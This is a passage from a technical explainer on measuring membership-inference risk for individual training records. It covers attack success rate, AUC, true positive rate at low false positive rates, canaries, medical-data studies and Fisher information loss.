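With 200 models, an evaluator would usually estimate record A's ASR at between 80% and 88%. That is precise enough to separate record A from an ordinary record, and halving the error would take four times as many models. The ASR and the area under the curve need relatively few models because every model contributes to them, whereas the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on OUT scores that occur once in a thousand models. For this reason, Dorseuil and colleagues chose the ASR, calculated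 from 200 models, as their reference measure of a record's vulnerability.

The formula is more precise than the count only if the distributions really are normal, so both are worth calculating. A large gap between the two results suggests that the normal curves fit badly. The count should also use models that were not used to fit the curves, since otherwise the attacker is partly guessing about data it has already seen.

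Errors of this size become a problem when an evaluator searches a large data set for its most exposed record. With 200 models, AUC estimates for a record that leaks nothing average 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. Among 50,000 such records, the highest estimate would be about 0.66.

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) audits a model that classifies table rows from examples supplied with the query. To guard against estimates that are high by chance, it reports the lower end of each estimate's 95% confidence interval. This helps, but such an interval is meant for a single record. If the attack did no better than guessing on 50,000 records, about 1,250 of them would still have a lower end above 0.5. It is safer to pick the most exposed records using one batch of models and then measure their ASR again on a fresh batch.

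Drawing every training set from one finite pool biases the measured variance, and training more models does not remove that bias. Jälkö and colleagues give a correction. If each training set takes N of the pool's N₊ records, the measured variance is roughly the true variance times 1 − N/N₊, or half the true variance when each model trains on half of the pool. If record A's standard deviation of 1 had been measured that way, the corrected value would be 1.41 and d would drop from 2 to 1.41. The ASR would then be 76.0% instead of 84.1%, and the AUC 0.841 instead of 0.921.

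This simple correction can overshoot because the randomness of training itself, such as the starting weights, does not depend on the pool. On census data, it underestimated the average AUC when the training sets were a large share of the pool. Jälkö and colleagues got better results by training models at two values of N/N₊ and using the two variances to work out how much of the spread comes from the choice of records. They recommend at least the simple correction for every analysis. That seems right for claims about a training method applied to fresh data. A developer who wants to know the risk within one particular data set probably should not apply it, since it widens the curves to include data sets the developer will never use.

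### The privacy risk score

ASR describes a training procedure, but an attacker who holds one released model wants to know how likely it is that this model was trained on the record. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, call that probability the privacy risk score. With members and non-members equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

r = p_in(output) / (p_in(output) + p_out(output))

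where p_in and p_out are the probabilities of the observed output for members and non-members.

The earlier calculation for record A, in which a confidence of 92.4% led to a 73% probability of membership, has the same form. The probability r varies widely between models. A typical model trained on record A gives it a score of 3, so r is 88%. A typical model trained without it gives a score of 1, so r is 12%. The best attacker answers "member" whenever r is above one half and is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. The ASR is the average of that larger probability over all training runs, which is 84.1%.

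Song and Mittal estimate r with much less computation, using a single shadow model. Because one model gives only one score per record, they fit one member distribution and one non-member distribution to all records of the same class, rather than to each record. They use a modified form of entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's prediction, as the output. Ordinary entropy is zero whenever the model gives one class a probability of 1, even if that class is wrong. The modified version is zero only if that class is correct, and infinite if it is wrong.

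They checked the scores by sorting records into bins and comparing each bin's score with the share of its records that were members. On three classifiers of shopping records, the typical error was between 0.05 and 0.09, compared with about 0.26 for the neural networks that earlier papers had used as attackers. The highest scores were less reliable. On a classifier of Texas hospital records, a threshold of 1, which should mean certainty, identified 21.2% of members, but only 85.4% of the records it flagged were members.

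Adversarial regularisation, a defence that trains a classifier to mislead a simulated attacker, lowered the average risk on the shopping data but raised it for some members. About 40 members (0.2%) had scores above 0.9 with the defence, whereas none had a score above 0.8 without it. Of all the records with scores above 0.9, 83.3% were members.

A privacy risk score is right on average for a group of records that the model treats similarly, but it can be badly wrong for one of them. As with a single loss threshold, an easy record gets a high score even if no model ever trained on it. The score also depends strongly on the record's class. Across the 100 classes of the hospital data, the average score in a class had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between the model's training and test accuracy in that class. The score is useful for estimating how many members an attacker could identify from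 one particular model, but the ASR from many models is a better measure of record A's exposure.

### Patient-level risk in medical AI

Knolle and colleagues carried out the largest study so far of record-level AUC on clinical data. They used seven data sets:

| Data set | Contents | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
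| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown |

The researchers trained 200 models for each data set, calculated the mean and variance of every record's IN and OUT scores from these models, and put them into the AUC formula for unequal widths. The models had about 1.5 million parameters, and their diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results. The researchers estimate repeating all the experiments would take about 900 hours on a single A100 GPU.

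An attacker who confirms that one of a patient's records was in the training data knows that the patient was too, so Knolle and colleagues give each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records. Each training set has to include either all of a patient's records or none of them. In early experiments the researchers sampled individual records instead and underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, presumably because the OUT models had often been trained on another picture of the same person.

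Taking the maximum can overstate or understate a patient's risk. The average EMBED patient has 18 or 19 mammograms, and the highest of that many noisy estimates will be somewhat above 0.5 even if none of the mammograms leaks. But an attacker with all the pictures could combine the evidence. Combining two records with a separation of 2 and independent scores would give an ASR of 92%, compared with 84% for either alone. Scores from the same patient are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

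In all seven data sets, a small group of patients was highly exposed, some with an AUC close to 1. For the same kind of model, the standard evaluation with one pooled ROC curve gave results close to random guessing. According to Knolle and colleagues, it did not reveal these patients even at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Both results can be true because a few highly exposed records barely change an average. If one record in a thousand had an AUC of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.5005.

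Knolle and colleagues also tested a less computationally demanding attack on two public chest X-ray models. It used RMIA with a third public model as the only reference and reached pooled AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so differences between the hospitals' images may account for part of that success. The researchers say these figures are not comparable with the standard evaluation, though a real attacker would often face the same mixture of hospitals.

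The researchers call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect, which is slightly generous. With curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a separation of 2.33 and an ASR of 88%, so about one guess in eight would be wrong. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement by the researchers' university, TUM, says that attackers could link some patients to a model with almost complete certainty. That fits the patients at the very top of the range better than those at 0.95. In the statement's example of possible harm, someone who recovered from cancer and donated their data applies for private insurance years later, and pays more because the insurer has learned that a tumour model was trained on their records.

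**Model size.** On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose steeply with what Knolle and colleagues call model capacity:

| Model | Share at AUC 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 0 |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

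This data set has no patient identifiers, so each picture counts as one patient. The shares correspond to roughly 2, 17 and 1,650 of the 16,523 pictures. The trend was similar on CheXpert, but overall exposure was lower.

Factors other than size probably contributed. The largest jump, a hundredfold, is between two versions of the same network trained at different image resolutions. The transformer trained on the larger images was also pretrained on more than 14 million natural images, and all the models used training settings chosen for the smallest one. The table supports the conclusion that more capable models exposed many more patients, but it does not show how much each change contributed.

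Knolle and colleagues compared each patient group's share of the most exposed records, the 1% with the highest AUC, with its share of the whole data set. In the emergency department data, Black patients' records appeared among these records 31% more often than expected, those of patients on Medicaid (the US public insurance for people with low incomes) 126% more often, and those of patients diagnosed with cancer 18% more often.

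The largest differences were in the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole data set, although the models were trained only to predict breast density and were not given the tumour findings. Extremely dense breasts were eight to nine times as common. Most over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their data set, but the overall correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate. The researchers conclude that group size explains part of the pattern, and warn that differences in breast density probably distort the comparison by race in the mammogram data.

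An attacker testing whether a model was trained on a patient's record may have only part of that record. The researchers repeated the attack on the emergency department data with 20 of the 64 features, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. They also repeated it on the electrocardiograms with one of the 12 leads. Success generally fell, but some patients still had a high AUC.

Knolle and colleagues retrained the electrocardiogram and mammogram models at several levels of differential privacy, and patient-level AUC fell as ε decreased. At ε = 1, some patients still had an AUC above the maximum that the guarantee allows for a single record. This did not violate the guarantee, which limits the influence of each record, because these patients had contributed several records. The researchers therefore recommend applying the guarantee to whole patients.

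Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that developers can train accurate medical models with strong privacy guarantees, and cite work in which the loss of accuracy was small. They also argue that privacy and performance inevitably conflict, especially for rare diseases, because a model has to fit unusual cases to predict them well. Both can be true if the loss falls mostly on rare cases, but average accuracy would then hide it, much as average attack success hides exposed patients. Anyone who adopts differential privacy because of such results should also check accuracy for small groups. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools.

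The study covers only models that classify or diagnose. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same patients would be most exposed to other attacks, such as reconstructing a record, and suggest testing generative models next. They also assume an attacker who can only query the model, and note that an attacker with access to its parameters would be a greater threat.

### Records that leak completely but rarely

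ASR and AUC both count a small advantage in every training run the same as a large advantage in a few. Suppose that in 2% of the runs that include a certain record, the model memorises it and gives it a score that no OUT model reaches, while in the other 98% its scores look just like OUT scores. The total variation distance is then 0.02, the ASR is 51% and the AUC is 0.51. An attacker who receives one of the models that memorised the record can be certain that it was in the training data. A record whose IN and OUT scores follow bell curves only 0.05 standard deviations apart has the same ASR, but an attacker never learns anything useful about it.

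With 200 shadow models, about 100 would include the record, and the leak would appear in two of them on average. There is a 13% chance that it would not appear at all. Even if it did, an ASR of 51% would be hard to distinguish from chance with a standard error of 3.5 points. Jälkö and colleagues also caution that the record-level AUC may miss low-probability leaks, although they still think it captures the overall risk to the most exposed individuals well.

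## Estimate the true positive rate at a low false positive rate

A record that leaks completely in 2% of training runs and a record whose IN and OUT curves are 0.05 standard deviations apart both have an ASR of 51%, but their true positive rates differ at a low false positive rate. At an FPR of 0.1%, or one false alarm per 1,000 models trained without the record, an attacker recognises about 2.1% of the models trained on the first record. For the second, the attacker recognises about 0.12%, hardly better than the 0.1% expected from blind guessing.

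Carlini and colleagues argued for this metric with a similar comparison of two attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is much of a threat. Accuracy also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed members, although an attacker may care far more about one than the other. For example, some attackers extract training data by generating many passages with a language model and using membership inference to pick out the ones that were in the training data. Missing one of these passages matters little to them, but every false alarm makes the result less useful.

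Accuracy and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate (FPR) rank attacks differently in practice too. On CIFAR-10, the loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues was right 59.4% of the time but recognised no members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack by Long and colleagues was right only 53.5% of the time but recognised 2.2% of members at the same FPR, because it makes confident guesses only about the 10% of records with the most unusual features. The loss threshold gets its accuracy from recognising non-members. The 1% of pictures with the highest losses were all non-members.

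A membership accusation that is right 84% of the time can still harm someone, since an insurer might act on it. A record with a high ASR is therefore not safe just because its TPR is low at an FPR of 0.1%.

### One threshold for everyone or one for each record

The usual evaluation attacks a single model and covers a whole population of records. The evaluator sets one threshold T for all of them and reports the share of members that score above it:

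TPR at FPR α = Pr(s > T | member), where T is the lowest threshold with Pr(s > T | non-member) ≤ α

For a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, the other 25,000 pictures are non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms.

Aerni and colleagues apply the same definition to one record x. They keep the record fixed, take the probabilities over many training runs, and give each record its own threshold:

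TPR_x at FPR α = Pr(s_x > T_x | x in the training data), where T_x is the lowest threshold with Pr(s_x > T_x | x left out) ≤ α

At the record level, an FPR of 0.1% means that the attacker wrongly labels this record as a training example in one of every 1,000 training runs that leave it out. A developer can use the population TPR to see what share of the training records an attacker could confidently identify, but one person would use the record-level TPR to see how likely the attacker is to identify them.

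To show how far apart these can be, Aerni and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd training method that they call "name and shame". Its output is 1 if one particular record is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Everyone else keeps their privacy, so an attacker can only guess blindly about them, and over the population

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records. With 50,000 records, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is at most 0.102%, and adding more harmless records brings it even closer to 0.1%. For the one unlucky record, the TPR is 100% at an FPR of zero.

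Ordinary training on ordinary data can come close to this. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, used 64 of them as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. The attack's average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 4% when they evaluated it one model at a time, as is usual. When they evaluated it separately for each picture, the most exposed picture had a TPR of 99.9%.

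The pictures with the highest rates had wrong labels or showed something ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) describes similar pictures that an attack picked out at an FPR of 1%, including a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. A model learns little about such cases from other pictures, so it has to memorise them to classify them correctly.

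### Canaries

Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, let alone 20,000 for each defence they want to compare. Aerni and colleagues reduce the number by inserting canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed record in the data. Attacking C canaries in each of S models gives S·C guesses, which must be much larger than 1/α. They use 500 canaries and 64 models, with each canary in a random half of the models. This gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

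Canaries have to be extreme for this to work. A random set of 500 pictures would have a joint TPR of about 4%, the same as the population. Even the 500 most exposed pictures in CIFAR-10 have a joint TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. But 500 pictures with random wrong labels closely matched the ROC curve of the single most exposed picture. A model trained on a cat labelled "ship" learns to predict "ship" for that picture, while a model trained without it confidently predicts "cat", so the IN and OUT curves are far apart.

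Canaries must also not make each other easier to learn. If all 500 showed boats on land, models would learn that boats can be on land, and it would be harder to tell whether any one picture was in the training set. Random wrong labels avoid this because they have no pattern for a model to learn.

Aerni and colleagues used canaries to re-examine several defences that come without a formal guarantee. The table compares the standard evaluation on random pictures with theirs, both at an FPR of 0.1%:

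| Training method | Test accuracy | TPR, random pictures | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| RelaxLoss: keeps the training loss above a floor | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD: a second model learns from synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| MoCo: learns image features without labels | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| SELENA: a second model learns from an ensemble | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
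| SimCLR: learns image features without labels | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP: randomises the confidence values | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

These models trained on nearly all of CIFAR-10, so the 13.4% isn't comparable with the 4% above. For HAMP, MoCo and SimCLR, the last column also reflects a stronger attack designed for each defence.

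The defences rank in a completely different order on canaries than on random pictures. DFKD looks like the best informal defence on random pictures but is the second worst on canaries. Its developers argued that it protects privacy because the final model is trained only on synthetic images, but some memorised information evidently passes through them. The two DP-SGD versions did best, although their noise was too weak for the formal guarantee to mean anything, with ε above 3,000 for the version tuned for 88% accuracy and above 100 million for the other. At 91.8% accuracy, however, DP-SGD had a canary TPR of 63.2%.

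The right canary depends on the training method. MoCo and SimCLR learn mostly without labels, so a wrong label has little effect on them, and Aerni and colleagues used pictures from ImageNet as canaries instead. SELENA trains an ensemble of models on different parts of the data, and a second model then learns each record's answer only from ensemble members that were not trained on that record. Mislabelled pictures alone gave a TPR of 13.8% against SELENA. The TPR rose to 52.7% when the pool also contained a copy of each picture, because the wrong label could then leak through the copy. It stayed near 50% because each copy was in only half of the training sets, and it reached 99.7% when the copies were always present.

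Canaries are useful for comparing training methods, but they give little information about record A. Jälkö and colleagues point out that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries. A canary might be a cat labelled "ship", and a clean data set may contain nothing that strange.

### How many models counting takes

Without canaries, an evaluator gets only one guess about record A per model. With 200 models, about 100 are OUT models, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of about 1%, the smallest nonzero rate the evaluator can measure.

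A measured FPR of zero on a small number of models is weak evidence that the true FPR is low. If the evaluator sets the threshold just above the highest of 100 OUT scores, none of those scores causes a false alarm, but the threshold's true FPR averages about 1% and exceeds 3% one time in 20. In general, if something doesn't happen in n trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that an FPR is below 0.1%, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 OUT models without a false alarm, or 6,000 models in total if half of them train on the record. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train each CIFAR-10 model, so training 6,000 one after another would take 25 days.

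The Clopper-Pearson interval gives such limits for any count. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, use it to report the uncertainty of a TPR. If the attacker recognises TP of P member cases, the interval with confidence 1 − c is

B(c/2; TP, P − TP + 1) < TPR < B(1 − c/2; TP + 1, P − TP)

B(q; x, y) is the value that a share q of the beta distribution with parameters x and y lies below. The interval leaves out a true rate only if it would produce a count as high as the observed one, or as low, with a probability below c/2. The same formula works for the FPR, with false alarms and OUT models in place of true positives and member cases. At 95% confidence it gives:

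| Count | Measured rate | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 false alarms in 100 OUT models | 0 | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 false alarm in 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 16 false alarms in 100 | 16% | 9.4% to 24.7% |
| 10 false alarms in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 37 true positives in 100 IN models | 37% | 28% to 47% |

The upper limit for zero false alarms is 3.6% instead of 3% because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The fourth row corresponds to the experiment with 20,000 models, where each picture had about 10,000 OUT scores. Even there, the FPR of a single picture is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

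A low FPR is harder to measure than the TPR. An evaluator who sees 37 true positives and one false positive can estimate the TPR reasonably well, but can't tell whether the FPR is 0.03% or 5%.

### A formula for very low rates

The fitted bell curves offer a way out, because they extend beyond the observed scores. When the IN and OUT curves have the same width σ, the threshold for a given FPR is μ_out − σ · Φ⁻¹(FPR). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies below −2.33. The TPR is the share of the IN curve above the threshold:

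TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

Record A has a separation of 2. At an FPR of 1%, its threshold is a score of 3.33, which corresponds to a confidence of 96.5%, and the TPR is Φ(−2.33 + 2) = 37%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold rises to a confidence of 98.4%, and the attacker recognises record A in 14% of the models trained on it. If members and non-members are equally common, 99.3% of these accusations are right. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) directly limits the share of accusations that are wrong, rather than the FPR.

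| Separation d | ASR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 (record A) | 84.1% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 95% | 82% |
| 6.2 | 99.9% | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, the most exposed picture in the CIFAR-10 experiment must have had a separation of about 6.2. The table also shows that an attacker can have a high ASR on a record and still rarely be certain about it.

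Fitting curves to the scores let Carlini and colleagues match an earlier attack by Ye and colleagues, which counts scores instead, while training 400 times fewer models.

If the widths differ, the formula for an attacker who puts a threshold on the score becomes

TPR = Φ((σ_out · Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ_in − μ_out) / σ_in)

Measuring the TPR at a low FPR can reverse the order in which other metrics rank two records. Suppose again that record A's IN standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1. Its AUC would rise from 0.921 to 0.963 and its ASR from 84% to 91.5%, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would fall from 14% to 1.5%, because the narrower IN curve hardly reaches the high scores where false alarms are rare. An attacker who uses the likelihood ratio would reach a TPR of 2.9%, according to Jälkö and colleagues' formula for this case. AUC alone is therefore not enough for someone who worries about confident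 accusations.

### Why the tails are fragile

With 100 OUT scores, there is a 90% chance that none of them lies above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. The formula then depends on a part of the curve where the evaluator probably has no data. Carlini and colleagues found that logit scores are approximately normal, but an approximation that works well in the middle can fail in the tails.

Tobaben and colleagues prove a version of the formula for any pair of curves with the same shape and width, assuming many examples per class and unlimited shadow models. The TPR can depend heavily on the shape. For example, the logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has somewhat heavier tails, and 100 scores would often be too few to distinguish it from a normal distribution. With a separation of 2, logistic curves give an ASR of 86%, close to the 84% for normal curves, but their TPR at an FPR of 0.1%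 is 3.6%, compared with 14% for normal curves.

A few unusual training runs can do similar harm. Suppose one in 100 OUT models trained on a near-copy of record A and therefore gives A a score from the IN curve. The AUC falls only from 0.921 to 0.917, but the FPR at the old threshold more than doubles, to 0.24%. To return to an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker has to raise the threshold, which lowers the TPR to only 7%.

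Even if the curves were exactly normal, the estimates would be rough. With 200 models, the 95% interval for d runs from 1.66 to 2.34. That puts record A's TPR between 25% and 51% at an FPR of 1%, and between 8% and 23% at 0.1%. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on an estimated mean and standard deviation. A threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% could give an actual FPR between 0.02% and 0.4%.

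With 200 models per record, 1% is probably the lowest FPR worth reporting, along with both the count and the formula. Figures for 0.1% are better treated as projections.

### Training sets drawn from one pool

The TPR at a low FPR depends strongly on d, so it is sensitive to anything that makes the curves look too narrow. Drawing every training set from one pool does this, because the training sets overlap and the models differ less than they should. If every model trained on the whole pool, only the randomness of training would spread out the scores. The simple correction by Jälkö and colleagues divides the measured variance by 1 − N/N₊, where each model trains on N of the pool's N₊ records.

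With half of the pool in each training set, this lowered record A's separation from 2 to 1.41 and its ASR from 84% to 76%. The TPR falls by a much larger proportion, from 37% to 18% at an FPR of 1% and from 14% to 4.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. An evaluator who counts true and false positives has to correct the target models' scores too, by multiplying each score's distance from the mean of its IN or OUT group by 1/√(1 − N/N₊). An attacker could not do this, because it requires knowing which models trained on the record.

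The simple correction overshoots when part of the variance comes from training itself. To separate the two parts, Jälkö and colleagues write

measured variance = (1 − N/N₊) · σ²_pool + σ²_rest

They keep the training set size fixed and vary the pool size, so two pool sizes give two equations. Suppose record A's variance is 1 when each training set takes half of the pool, and 1.4 when it takes a tenth. Then σ²_pool is 1, σ²_rest is 0.5 and the full variance is 1.5. The separation is 1.63, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 7.3%, between the uncorrected 14% and the simple correction's 4.7%. However, when each training set takes only a tenth of the pool, only a tenth of the models are IN models for any given record, so estimating the IN variance takes many more models.

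They tested both corrections on 100 records in each of two settings. The first was TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads training records as part of its input, with 1,000 records of US census data. The second was an image network with its last layer retrained on 1,000 tissue images from PatchCamelyon. They trained 2,048 models for each of several values of N/N₊ between 0.1 and 0.9, and compared the results with models whose training sets came from the full population. Without a correction, the average AUC was too high, and the error grew with N/N₊. On the tissue images, both corrections brought the average AUC close to that of the full-population models. On the census data, the correction with two variance parts was generally closer.

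### Pooling scores over records

Since one record has too few OUT scores for a low FPR, evaluators often combine the scores of many records and models into one long list and draw a single ROC curve. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR and TPR of the combined list are the averages of the record-level rates:

FPR(τ) = average over x of FPR_x(τ), TPR(τ) = average over x of TPR_x(τ)

A threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% on the list therefore fixes only the average, and the FPR of an individual record can be far from it. For example, a list of 1,000 records might contain 10 like record A and 990 that leak almost nothing, with a separation of 0.1. The evaluator sets a single threshold on the likelihood ratio so that the combined FPR is 0.1%. The 990 safe records never produce a ratio that high, so all the false alarms fall on the 10 exposed records. Each of those has an FPR of 10%, a hundred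 times the reported rate.

The TPR has the same problem. The attacker recognises each exposed record 76% of the time, and the combined TPR is 0.76%. If every record had an FPR of 0.1%, the exposed ones would have a TPR of 14% and the average would be 0.28%.

Jälkö and colleagues repair this by rescaling each record's scores before combining them:

s′ = sign(μ_in − μ_out) · (s − μ_out) / σ_out

After this step, every record's OUT scores follow a standard normal distribution, so one threshold gives the same FPR for all records. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1%. The offline version of LiRA makes the same adjustment. The FPR is correct even if a record's IN and OUT curves have different widths, but thresholding the rescaled score is the best possible test only when the widths are equal.

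They compared the two methods' estimates at an FPR of 1% with the actual average of record-level TPRs, calculated from 4,096 shadow models. They tested TabPFN on census data, this time with training sets of 10,000 records, and pretrained image networks adapted to 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Plain pooling overestimated the average, while rescaled pooling came close even with 64 models. Correcting for the finite pool lowered all the figures but didn't change this pattern.

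Plain pooling describes an attacker who wants to identify as many members as possible in one model and doesn't care who gets falsely accused. That attacker would do best with a single threshold on the likelihood ratio. The combined figure is misleading about individuals, though, and Jälkö and colleagues stress that the rescaled average doesn't describe the most exposed record either. Aerni and colleagues also pool their canaries' scores, but this should matter less because the canaries are all meant to be about equally exposed.

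Rescaling also offers a partial check on the tails. With 50,000 records and 100 OUT scores each, an evaluator has five million rescaled scores, and about 0.1% of them should lie above 3.09 if the normal curves fit. If the share is much higher, the curves underestimate the false alarms. A share near 0.1% is weaker evidence, because one record with a heavy tail would barely change the total share.

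### More examples per class

Tobaben and colleagues studied how the TPR at a fixed FPR changes with the size of the training set. They began with a simple classifier that averages S examples per class and assigns a new record to the class whose average it matches best. One record contributes a share 1/S to its class average, while the random variation of that average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√S. The separation d is the ratio of that share to the variation, so it falls in proportion to 1/√S. When d is small, the TPR exceeds the FPR by an amount proportional to d, so four times as many examples per class halve the excess. They prove this for individual records and for the average over records.

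Real classifiers behaved similarly when they started from a pretrained network. Tobaben and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on several image collections and attacked it with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. On a logarithmic scale, the excess fell along nearly straight lines as S grew, with slopes around −0.5 at the higher FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, a regression on the numbers of classes and examples per class explained 93% of the variation. Leakage increased with the number of classes. The regression also predicted leakage reasonably well for a different pretrained network, but underestimated it for networks trained from scratch.

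The most exposed record benefited much less from extra data. Tobaben and colleagues trained 257 models on the PatchCamelyon images, attacked each one using the others as shadow models, and calculated a TPR for every record. The high quantiles of these rates had slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the theory. The maximum had a slope of −0.27, so halving the excess takes about 13 times as many examples, rather than four times as many. With at least 32,768 examples per class, the slope was −0.35, and halving the excess takes about seven times as many.

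The decline is probably slow partly because of noise. With about 128 IN and 128 OUT scores per record, the estimated TPR of a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points at an FPR of 10%. Among 50,000 such records, the highest estimate would be around 25%, and adding training data would not lower it. This noise hardly affects the quantiles, so they are the more reliable result.

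Tobaben and colleagues also extrapolated how many examples per class a model trained without differential privacy would need to leak no more than a guarantee with ε = 1 allows at an FPR of 10%. They arrived at 160 for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed record. For comparison, the largest of the seven medical data sets that Knolle and colleagues studied has 418,007 records in total. Even with enough examples, an attacker who knows some of the other training records might succeed, because the analysis by Tobaben and colleagues treats those records as random.

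## Calculate Fisher information loss for each example

A record's contents can be private even when everyone knows the record was in the training data. For example, a census includes nearly everyone in a country, but their answers are not public. Hannun and colleagues' Fisher information loss (FIL) measures how precisely an attacker could estimate a record's contents, and calculating it doesn't require shadow models.

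### Fisher information

Suppose a statistician publishes the mean of 100 values after adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker knows 99 of the values and wants the remaining one. Raising that value by one unit raises the mean by 0.01, which shifts the distribution of the published number by a fifth of its standard deviation. The old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so the published number is little help in telling a value of 50 from 51.

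Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of an output changes when an unknown quantity changes. Let p(o; z) be the probability density of the output o when the unknown quantity is z. The slope

g(o) = ∂ log p(o; z) / ∂z

shows how much more likely the output o would become, in relative terms, if z rose slightly. It is positive for some outputs and negative for others, and its average is zero because the total probability is always 1. The Fisher information is the average of its square:

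I(z) = E[g(o)²]

If the output follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, and its mean changes by *a* for each unit change in z, then I(z) = *a*²/σ². For the published mean, this is (0.01 / 0.05)² = 0.04.

Fisher information limits how well anyone can estimate z. An estimate ẑ is unbiased if it is right on average over the noise, whatever the true value. Its average must then rise by one unit whenever z does, and differentiating that average gives E[ẑ · g] = 1. Because g averages zero, this is the covariance of ẑ and g. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

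Var(ẑ) ≥ 1 / I(z)

This is the Cramér-Rao bound. For the published mean, an unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 25, so its standard deviation is at least 5. The attacker can reach this limit by multiplying the published mean by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100, and then subtracting the 99 known values.

### The training record as the unknown

Researchers used Fisher information as a privacy measure before they applied it to machine-learning models. Farokhi and Sandberg (2018), in *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information*, measured the privacy of database entries this way, and calculated which noise protects them best when the noise has to stay within set limits. Hannun and colleagues treat the training data as the unknown and the noisy model parameters as the output. (Some membership scores also use a Fisher information matrix,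 but it describes the model's parameters rather than a record.)

A data set with n records, each with k features and a label, contains n(k + 1) numbers. The Fisher information matrix has one row and one column for each of them:

I_h(D) = −E_h[∇²_D log p(h | D)]

Here h is the trained model, p(h | D) is the density with which training on D produces it, and ∇²_D is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the data. For smooth densities, this definition agrees with the average squared slope. Hannun and colleagues say that a model has an FIL of η if the matrix's largest singular value is at most η². That singular value is the Fisher information about the most exposed combination of numbers in the data. The Cramér-Rao bound implies that any unbiased estimate of a number in the data has a standard deviation of at least 1/η.

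To get the FIL of one record, an evaluator keeps only that record's block of k + 1 rows and columns. The same method works for one attribute or a group of people. This is equivalent to assuming that the attacker knows all the other data. An attacker who knows less cannot do better, so the bound still holds.

The matrix is simplest when training itself is deterministic and the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each finished parameter:

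I = JᵀJ / σ², η = ‖J‖ / σ

J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each parameter with respect to each number in the record, and ‖J‖ is its largest singular value. So η is the furthest the parameters can move per unit change in the record, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For the published mean, the Jacobian has a single entry of 1/100, so η = 1 / (100 × 0.05) = 0.2 for each of the 100 values.

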